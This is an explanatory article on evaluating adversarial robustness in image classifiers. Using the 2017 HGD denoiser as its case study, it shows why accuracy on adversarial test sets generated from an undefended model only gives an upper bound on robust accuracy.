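# Adversarial test sets generated against an undefended model: what accuracy on them shows about robustness

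## Adversarial examples and the ways of testing against them

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made small changes so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, an altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier gives it a different label. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004. It dates the modern form to 2013, when two groups independently found that they could generate such inputs for neural networks using gradients.

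Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples. Some retrain the model, some clean up the input before it reaches the model, and some add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. To test a defence, its designers often attack the undefended model (the original, without any added defence or robust training) and save the perturbed inputs as a fixed adversarial test set. They then measure the fixed-set accuracy, which is the share of these inputs that the defended model (the complete system with every added part) classifies correctly. This procedure takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it never attacks the defended model. How much that matters depends on how the attacks work and what the attacker knows.

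### How much the attacker may change

Causing a misclassification is trivial if the attacker can change the input without limit, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, which limits the size of the change. Given a natural input x and a distance measure D, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Some papers also require that the model classified x correctly.

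The most common distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. Others are the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) and the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). A typical ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers commonly receive those numbers divided by 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each stored value by up to 8. The attacker can change all the values at once, and an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each).

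The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to classify correctly. Real attackers don't have to respect an ℓ∞ limit, but Carlini and colleagues defend the simplified problem by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the 8/255 limit as their example of a simple, well-defined threat, and describe robustness to such small perturbations as still largely unsolved.

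Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Testers can't try every change, so they run an attack that searches for one that makes the model misclassify the input.

### Following the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers adapt the method used to train them. During training, a loss function L measures how badly the model did on an input x with correct label y. The training algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters θ, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), and the attacker uses it to change the image so that the loss increases. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient has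 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) explained why such small changes to an input do so much damage. Suppose a model only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the total shifts by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, a typical shift would be less than twice the average weight size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued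 that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

The attack that follows from this argument is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, not its size. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so if the loss were linear, the most damaging change would shift every pixel by the full amount allowed. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on perturbed ones at ε = 0.25. This is a large limit, but the digits stay readable because they are nearly black and white.

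In a deep network the loss curves, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to what happens eight steps away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

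where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the budget whenever a step leaves it. For ℓ∞ the projection is just clipping. Take the pixel value of 100 again, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, and start it at a random point within the budget, say 95. If the gradient points upwards every time, seven steps would carry it to 109, and the projection puts it back at 108.

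Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. No similar evidence supports FGSM. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors meant it to demonstrate linearity, not to be a strong test, and that many defences stop it almost perfectly but remain vulnerable to other attacks. PGD also needs enough iterations to be a reliable test. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a budget of 8/255, attacks of this type generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. They advise testers to double the number of iterations and check that the attack's success rate does not rise.

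In either formula, θ can be the parameters of any model the attacker has. The source model supplies the gradients, and the target model, which can be a different model, is the one whose accuracy is then measured.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its gradients, so the source and target are the same model. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may be able to send the target inputs and see its outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient from how the scores change. If they are only labels, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two classes. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered it not unusual for these query-based attacks to take more than 100,000 queries, but NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

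In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on their own source model, without querying the target, and then sends the perturbed inputs to the target. Inputs that fool one model often fool the other.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from its access to the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The weakest, called the zero-knowledge adversary, attacks the unsecured model and does not know that a detector is in place. Others call this an oblivious attack. The adaptive attack is at the opposite extreme. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works.

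NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive ones, but a white-box attack can also be a standard attack run unchanged on the full defended model. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran unmodified PGD on a classifier together with the neural network placed in front of it to remove adversarial noise. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255. The other defence in the paper, Pixel Deflection, required an adaptive attack. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with their neighbours, an operation that has no usable derivative, so Athalye and Carlini had to substitute an approximate gradient for that step for PGD to succeed.

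An attack can also be adaptive without being white-box. One of Carlini and Wagner's attackers knows what type of detector is in use and how it was trained, but cannot see the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute on different data, designs an attack that defeats the substitute, and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the real system.

An adaptive attack made with too little effort may also show little about robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks defeated all thirteen, and most were simpler than those the designers had tried.

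### White-box access to what?

When a defence is a separate part fitted to an existing classifier, some papers use "white-box" to mean access to the classifier alone, and others use it to mean access to the classifier with the defence attached.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the noise-removing network that Athalye and Carlini broke. Liao and colleagues call an attack white-box when the model used to generate it is the target model or contains the target model. Their target model is the pretrained classifier that the denoiser protects, so an attack on the bare classifier counts as white-box even though the denoiser wasn't used to compute it. They acknowledge in a footnote that by Carlini and Wagner's definition these "should be called oblivious attacks".

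Five years later, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) gave the same procedure the opposite label. It uses "black-box" for an attacker who generates examples for the unsecured network without knowing about the defence, and "white-box" for one who also knows the defence's parameters. Mądry and colleagues likewise use "black-box" for perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy of their network.

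A careful reader can work out from each of these papers what was done, but a figure for "white-box accuracy" can mislead when it is quoted without explaining what the attacker knew. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, avoids this problem by classifying attackers separately by their knowledge of the victim model and their knowledge of the detector. Under this scheme, an oblivious attacker can have complete knowledge of the victim model and none of the detector.

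Defining the target as the model under test, including its defence, avoids the confusion. Only an attack computed with access to that whole system tests the defence directly. An attack computed on the undefended model is a transfer attack against the defended one, no matter how much the attacker knew about the original.

### Replaying a set and attacking afresh

To compare models on a saved adversarial set, a tester picks a source model, usually the undefended one, runs FGSM or PGD on it for each test image, and stores the results. The tester then runs every model on the same stored images and counts the correct answers. Each additional model needs only one pass over the images, and the test doesn't use that model's gradients.

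A fresh attack runs a new search on each model, using gradients that pass through the entire defended system from input to final label. Each model therefore gets its own set of perturbed images. A 20-step PGD attack needs 20 gradient computations per image, and the tester has to repeat them for every model.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that works in the second way. The leaderboard assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of each model. It tests models on CIFAR-10 with a standard suite of four attacks, three gradient-based and one query-based, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each attack is run only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of model, such as those with zero gradients, because of gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker although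 adversarial examples still exist. They also invite adaptive attacks where the suite's result looks unreliable.

The way adversarial examples are generated can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist PGD and tested it at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack on the model itself and to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On images made by running the 7-step attack on a copy of the network with only ordinary training, its accuracy was 86.0%, just below its accuracy on clean images. On images made by attacking an independent copy with the same robust training, its accuracy was 64.2%.

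## How such a set is built: the image denoiser of 2017

In December 2017, Liao and colleagues published a defence for image classifiers and described in detail the adversarial images they tested it on. The defence, called the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), is a neural network trained to undo an attacker's changes to a photograph before it reaches an ordinary classifier. HGD preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy on the saved images and won a large competition. In 2018, two other groups attacked the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

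### A denoiser in front of a classifier

The classifier is Inception v3, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Liao and colleagues left it unchanged and put a second network in front of it. The second network estimates the perturbation in an image and subtracts the estimate, and Inception v3 then classifies the result.

Liao and colleagues first trained the denoiser to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. At ε = 16 (on the 0–255 scale), the average difference from the original image fell by more than 60%, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below Inception v3's accuracy of 14.4% with no denoiser. They measured the remaining perturbation inside Inception v3 and found that it grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was nearly as large as the perturbation from an untreated adversarial image.

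They therefore changed what the denoiser was trained to match. The new loss compares the classifier's response to the cleaned image x̂ with its response to the original x:

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$$

Here f_l is the output of layer l of Inception v3, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. By default, Liao and colleagues set l to the layer that produces the logits, the raw class scores that determine the classifier's label. Training updates the denoiser's parameters and keeps the classifier's fixed.

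The resulting images are noisier, pixel for pixel, than the adversarial images given to the denoiser. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the attacker's perturbation and adds a "favorable perturbation" of its own that makes the image easier to classify. They also wrote that the denoiser's ability depends on how well the training attacks represent the attacks it will face.

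### Making the images

To train the denoiser, Liao and colleagues took 30,000 photographs from ImageNet's training images, 30 for each class, and applied seven attacks to each photograph, which gave 210,000 perturbed images. Four of the attacks were FGSM, computed one each on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, ResNet-50 v2, and all three networks combined. The other three were iterative FGSM (PGD without the random starting point) on the combined networks, with two, four and eight steps. The team drew the budget for each image at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16.

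For testing, they took 10,000 different photographs, ten per class, from ImageNet's validation images. They made the set that they call WhiteTestSet by running two attacks on each photograph, at ε = 4 and again at ε = 16:

- FGSM on undefended Inception v3
- four-step iterative FGSM on the undefended three-network combination, which includes Inception v3

This gave four perturbed versions of every photograph, or 40,000 saved images. A second set, BlackTestSet, uses the same photographs, budgets and numbers of steps, but both attacks use Inception v4 as the source model. None of the denoiser's training images were made from that network.

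The denoiser wasn't used to make either set. If f is Inception v3 and D is the denoiser, the defended model computes f(D(x)). FGSM on Inception v3 follows the gradient of L(f(x), y), which doesn't involve D. This is why Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that the attacks they call white-box are oblivious.

The test images also resemble the training images in ways that favour the denoiser. The photographs were new to it, but both WhiteTestSet attacks are among the seven used for training, they were run on the same networks as in training, and both budgets fall within the training range.

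Liao and colleagues checked several kinds of generalisation. BlackTestSet uses attacks generated from a new source model. They also trained the denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250, where it scored 73.9% at ε = 4 and 65.7% at ε = 16. These are useful checks on whether the denoiser had merely memorised its training images. In all of them, though, the attacker does not take the denoiser into account.

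### What the saved images showed

Liao and colleagues ran each model on the same two sets, and the table gives the share of images each model classified correctly. The label-guided denoiser is a variant trained directly on the classifier's errors, using the correct labels. The adversarially trained Inception v3 has no denoiser, but its training included adversarial images made from several networks.

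| Model | Clean images | WhiteTestSet, ε = 4 | WhiteTestSet, ε = 16 | BlackTestSet, ε = 4 | BlackTestSet, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| With pixel-trained denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| With logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| With label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
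| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| ResNet, undefended | 78.5% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 48.6% |

The logit-guided denoiser looks very effective here. At ε = 4, its accuracy is 75.2%, only one point below its accuracy on clean images.

The ResNet in the last row has no defence, yet it scored 63.3% on images that reduced Inception v3 to 14.5%, simply because it is a different network from the one under attack. The four-step attack complicates this comparison because its source models include a ResNet, but the supplement gives separate scores for each attack. On the FGSM images made from Inception v3 alone at ε = 4, Liao and colleagues report 21.6% for undefended Inception v3, 76.0% with the denoiser and 68.5% for the undefended ResNet. Switching networks therefore gains 47 points, compared with 54 for the denoiser. At ε = 16 the switch gains only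 about half as much as the denoiser, which suggests that the denoiser counters these particular perturbations and doesn't only make the system different from the source.

The label-guided denoiser correctly classified 75.8% of the WhiteTestSet images at ε = 4, but only 74.9% of the clean ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a model's robust accuracy can't be higher than its clean accuracy. A score above clean accuracy means that the saved perturbations, on average, didn't hurt this model.

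The separate scores also show that FGSM was a weak attack. Undefended Inception v3 did slightly better against it at ε = 16 (23.9%) than at ε = 4 (21.6%), although the attacker had four times the budget. A longer single step can do less damage because the loss is not linear in the input. With the four-step attack, the larger budget lowered accuracy from 7.4% to 4.8%. These opposite changes nearly cancel in the averages, which are 14.5% at ε = 4 and 14.4% at ε = 16.

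For the adversarially trained Inception v3, WhiteTestSet is a transfer attack too, since its source models don't include that network. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues made a new set "for fair comparison", with the adversarially trained network as a source model. The network scored 71.4% and 61.7% on it at the two budgets, and adding a denoiser raised those scores to 75.0% and 72.5%. But they again computed the perturbations without the denoiser, so only the network without a denoiser was tested on an attack against itself.

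They also tried a stronger transfer attack, which took eight steps against a combination of five networks. At ε = 16, the logit-guided denoiser scored 59.4% and the adversarially trained network scored 59.3%. On BlackTestSet, the denoiser had led by ten points at the same ε.

### First place against 145 attacks

HGD also faced attacks written by other people, in a contest that Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe the contest in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. The organisers held it because researchers who propose a defence can't test it adequately on attacks they prepared themselves, since a new attack may work in a way they did not expect. In a competition, independent teams have an incentive to break each other's defences.

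Teams submitted 107 defence programs and 156 attack programs. Of the attacks, 91 tried to cause any error and 65 tried to produce a particular wrong label. The organisers ran each attack on 5,000 photographs that no team had seen, with a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 chosen at random for each batch of 100. They clipped any change that exceeded the budget, then ran every defence on all the resulting images. The attackers did not know which defences they would face and could not query them. The competition therefore produced a very large fixed adversarial test set built by many teams.

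A defence d earned one point for each image it labelled correctly. With A as the set of attacks, N as the number of photographs, I_k as the k-th photograph and y_k as its correct label, its score was

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

where the square brackets count 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. This is the defence's average accuracy over all attacks. The organisers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time. They list the winner's points as well as its score, and together these imply that 145 attacks counted, or 725,000 perturbed images.

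The winning entry was a larger version of HGD. Liao and colleagues trained it on 14 versions of each of 15,000 photographs: one clean, one with random noise and 12 adversarial. Most of the adversarial versions came from iterative attacks on combinations of seven or eight networks. The team put a separate denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. The system scored 95.3%, against 92.4% for the runner-up.

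After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that damaged it most. For the winner this was 11.8%. That barely affected its average, because one attack among 145 can lower the score by at most 0.7 points. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that finished 24th with an average of 87.2%. Many of the attacks were also easy to resist. The organisers' FGSM baseline fooled the defences on only 35% of images, and they describe the attacks aimed at a particular label as much weaker than the others.

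There was already a hint of HGD's weakness in the competition data. One submitted attack made the winning system misclassify 88% of the images, even though the attack's designers had never had access to that system.

### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, classed the WhiteTestSet procedure as a transfer attack, with the undefended model as its source. They first reproduced the high accuracy, with their copy of the defended model classifying 75% of the transferred images correctly on ImageNet at ε = 2. Then they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, following the gradient of L(f(D(x)), y), and accuracy fell to 0%. This required no special technique, since the denoiser is a differentiable network.

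Athalye and Carlini used the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released, and reduced the system's accuracy to 0% at ε = 4. They also chose a wrong label at random for each image and made the system output that label every time. An attacker who can do this controls the system's answer, which is much worse than causing an occasional mistake.

Neither budget exceeds 4, the smaller of the two budgets HGD's designers used for their test sets. Any image within a budget of 2 is also within a budget of 16, so a model with no robust accuracy at 2 has none at 16 either. The defended model had scored 69.2% on WhiteTestSet at ε = 16.

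The same paper by Athalye and Carlini covers Pixel Deflection, which appeared at the same 2018 computer-vision conference as HGD. Pixel Deflection makes random changes to each image, so an attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Athalye and Carlini therefore counted an attempt to force a chosen label as successful only if the system gave that label nine times out of ten. By this standard they succeeded on 97% of images, and accuracy was again 0%.

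Liao and colleagues paid less attention to direct attacks on HGD because they considered such attacks less likely against real systems than transfer attacks. Athalye and Carlini replied that a serious attacker would allow for the possibility of a defence. Carlini and Wagner had described the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some defences failed even against it.

### A denoiser from 2025

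Researchers still publish denoisers with test results that are hard to interpret. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues propose one in *Trans-defense* (2025) that separates an image into coarse structure and fine detail, because they found that attacks mostly disturb the fine detail. It processes both with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and rebuilds a clean image. They then retrain the classifier on the denoiser's output.

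On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier had 92.1% accuracy on clean images and as little as 1.3% on attacked ones. With the full defence, accuracy was between 83.3% and 84.1% under four attacks: FGSM, PGD and two other iterative variants of FGSM. A good part of the gain comes from retraining the classifier. With the denoiser alone, accuracy under PGD was 74.8%, compared with 83.3% for the full system.

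Pramanick and colleagues don't say which model they attacked to get these figures. They describe the denoiser's input as an example from "the attacked dataset", and they compare the classifier's accuracy on attacked images before and after adding the defence. This description fits a set made once on the bare classifier, as in Liao and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't rule out a fresh attack on the classifier and denoiser together. They also don't say how many steps PGD took.

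One of their comparison figures is weak evidence that they used transferred images. They report 64.8% accuracy under PGD, at a budget of 0.05, for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. That budget is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. Mądry and colleagues' own classifier scored only 50.0% under a direct attack at 8/255, and a larger budget should have produced a lower figure. Transferred images would explain the gap, since they reduced that classifier's accuracy much less, but differences in the networks or in the strength of PGD could also explain it.

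Pramanick and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the denoiser. They cite HGD and Pixel Deflection, but neither of the 2018 papers that broke those defenses.

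## What accuracy on a fixed set measures

The image denoiser had 75% accuracy on transferred images and 0% under the direct attack by Uesato and colleagues. These results are consistent because the first is accuracy on a fixed set and the second gives the robust accuracy. An inequality with a two-line proof relates the two quantities.

### The two quantities

Let g be the target model, including any defence. The test has n clean inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, and for each xᵢ the tester has saved one perturbed version, x′ᵢ. The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Fixed-set accuracy is then

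$$F(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_i) = y_i\big]$$

Robust accuracy replaces the saved version with the worst version that the budget allows:

$$R(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here δ is a change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. The minimum is 1 if g classifies every allowed version of xᵢ correctly and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number values, so the number of allowed versions can have 3,780 digits, and a fixed set contains only one of those versions.

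Since x′ᵢ is one of the allowed versions of xᵢ, the minimum can't be larger than the value at x′ᵢ:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\big[g(x'_i) = y_i\big] \quad \text{for every } i$$

Averaging both sides over the n inputs gives R(g) ≤ F(g).

The proof requires that both averages cover the same clean inputs, that every saved change is within the budget, and that yᵢ is still the correct label for x′ᵢ. Some common methods of building a test set violate one of these conditions, and the score can then fall below the robust accuracy. The proof also assumes that g always gives the same label to the same input. Croce and colleagues point out that robust accuracy itself is defined differently for a defence with random steps.

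The proof doesn't use the source model, so the inequality holds whether the saved changes came from PGD on the undefended model, came from random noise, or are zero, as with the clean test images.

### What low and high scores prove

A low score on a fixed set proves that a model is not robust. If the model scores 14%, its robust accuracy is 14% or lower, no matter who made the set or how.

A high score leaves a wider range of possible robust accuracies. If a model scores 75%, its robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 75%, and the denoiser's turned out to be at the bottom of that range. Each correct answer shows only that one point failed to fool the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one method that works, and a defender, who has to show that no method can.

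*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) illustrates the problem with a cipher that moves every letter forward by 13 places. Anyone can decode it by moving the letters back by 13. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack stops working, but the new cipher is no more secure. In the same way, a defence that changes the model slightly can make saved perturbations fail without removing the model's adversarial examples.

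A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness the more likely it was to succeed against a weak model. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would detect adversarial examples if the model had any. Testing the denoiser on the saved images did not reveal the adversarial examples it had.

Fixed-set scores are also a poor basis for ranking defences. Each score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a defence with a higher score may be less robust. Uesato and colleagues used transfer attacks on three ImageNet defences at ε = 2 (on the 0–255 scale). Accuracy was 75% for a denoiser, 36% for a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, and 15% for JPEG compression. Attacks on the complete systems reduced all three to 1% or less. Carlini warns against comparing a new defence's score on fixed attacks with an older defence's score under adaptive attacks. This comparison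 is even less fair, and he calls it the most common in the literature.

### A worked example

The gap is easy to calculate for linear classifiers. Suppose the source and target models each label an input positive if the weighted sum of its four values is above zero. The source has weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and the target has weights (2, 2, −1, −1). The attacker may change each input value by up to ε = 0.1.

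To attack a positive input using the source, the attacker lowers all four values by 0.1, which reduces the source's score by 0.4. The same change has a smaller effect on the target's score:

$$2(-0.1) + 2(-0.1) - 1(-0.1) - 1(-0.1) = -0.2$$

An attacker who knew the target's weights would lower the first two values and raise the last two:

$$2(-0.1) + 2(-0.1) - 1(0.1) - 1(0.1) = -0.6$$

The table shows the target's scores for ten positive inputs.

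| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After the saved change | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| After the worst allowed change | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The target classifies nine of the ten saved inputs correctly, so its fixed-set accuracy is 90%. Only three inputs stay positive under the worst allowed change, so its robust accuracy is 30%. Inputs 2 to 7 are vulnerable, but they count as correct in the fixed-set accuracy.

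A stronger attack on the source wouldn't close the gap. The saved change is already the most damaging one for the source, so a thousand steps of PGD would end at the same point. Uesato and colleagues argue that in transfer attacks generally, even a perfect attack on the source may not fool the target.

A second target has weights (2, −2, 1, −1) and the same ten clean scores. The effects of the saved change cancel exactly, so its fixed-set accuracy is 100%. The worst allowed change still lowers its scores by 0.6, so its robust accuracy is again 30%. The two targets are equally robust and differ only in how closely their gradients align with the source's.

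### Combining several sets

A tester who has several sets made from the same clean inputs can get a tighter bound by counting an input as correct only if the target classifies every saved version of it correctly. With m sets, where x′ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the version of input i in set k, the combined score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{k = 1,\dots,m} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i'^{(k)}) = y_i\big]$$

This is never higher than the lowest score on a single set, but it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy because all m versions are within the budget.

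Suppose a model scores 80% on each of two sets made from the same 100 inputs. If it misclassifies inputs 1 to 20 in the first set and inputs 21 to 40 in the second, an attacker can fool it on 40 inputs, so the combined score is 60%. The average and the lower of the two scores are both 80%. If the same 20 inputs fail in both sets, the combined score is 80%. The tester needs the results for each input, because the two percentages alone are consistent with any combined score from 60% to 80%.

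Carlini and colleagues recommend this method of scoring, although they say that the most damaging single attack often gives nearly the same result. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applies the same rule to direct attacks and introduces AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the most damaging single attack left 59.54% accuracy and the four combined left 59.53%. For another, the attacks left 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8% individually, an average of 48.8%, but 26.9% combined. The classifier's designers had reported 66.9%.

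Adding test sets helps only if their perturbations differ. In the linear example, every source model with four positive weights produces the same perturbation, so adding a hundred sets from such models would leave the first target's score at 90%.

### Why error bars do not help

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score when each answer is right or wrong. If p is the share of correct answers, it is

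$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 75% on 10,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74.2% to 75.8%. The formula treats the inputs as a random sample from a larger population of inputs perturbed in the same way, and the interval is for the model's accuracy on that population. It doesn't apply to attacks that the tester didn't try.

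The problem with accuracy on a fixed adversarial set is bias. Uesato and colleagues note that the average loss on an ordinary test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but testing against one attack gives an estimate biased in the model's favour. Using a million saved images would reduce the standard error to 0.04 points but wouldn't reduce the bias.

Liao and colleagues' test of the denoiser shows how much the two kinds of error can differ in size. Their score of 75.2% at ε = 4 came from 20,000 saved images, two versions of each of 10,000 photographs. If all the images were independent, the standard error would be 0.31 points. But the model will tend to get both versions of a photograph right or both wrong, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error for related items like these. Here it can't exceed 0.43 points, the value for 10,000 independent photographs. Athalye and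 Carlini later found a robust accuracy of 0% at the same budget, which is more than 170 of these larger standard errors below the original score.

Error bars are still useful for comparing two models on the same saved images. Suppose the models score 75% and 74% on 10,000 images. Treating the results as independent gives the one-point difference a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Miller's paired method accounts for both models' tendency to fail on the same images. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points and the difference is statistically significant. The first model is probably better on perturbations of this kind, but it could still have lower robust accuracy.

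### Direct attacks and certificates

A direct white-box attack also gives only an upper bound. PGD on g returns one perturbed version of each input, so the same proof applies. The bound is usually tighter because the search follows the target's own gradient, although gradient masking can reverse this. A better attack can lower it further. For example, Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier scored 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and Croce and Hein later measured 44.0% with AutoAttack. Across the 49 models without random steps that they tested, including this one, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

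Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method is fast in every case. It is sometimes possible for small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write the network as a set of linear constraints, with on/off variables for units that may or may not be active. A solver then either finds an allowed change that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one or proves that there is none. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that the others had none, so its robust accuracy on those digits is exactly 95.62%. Across the networks they tested, they also found more adversarial examples than PGD did. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of this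 kind cover only the specific inputs tested, so sampling error is the right concern for an exact result like this.

Other certified methods save time by proving robustness for some inputs and leaving the rest undecided. The share they certify is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Interval bound propagation, for example, works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range that contains every value each unit could take under the allowed changes. It certifies an input if the range for the correct class's score is entirely above the range for every other class's score. In the linear example, each of the target's scores can move by at most 0.6 in either direction, so the method certifies the three inputs that score above 0.6. That is 30% of the inputs, the same as the robust accuracy.

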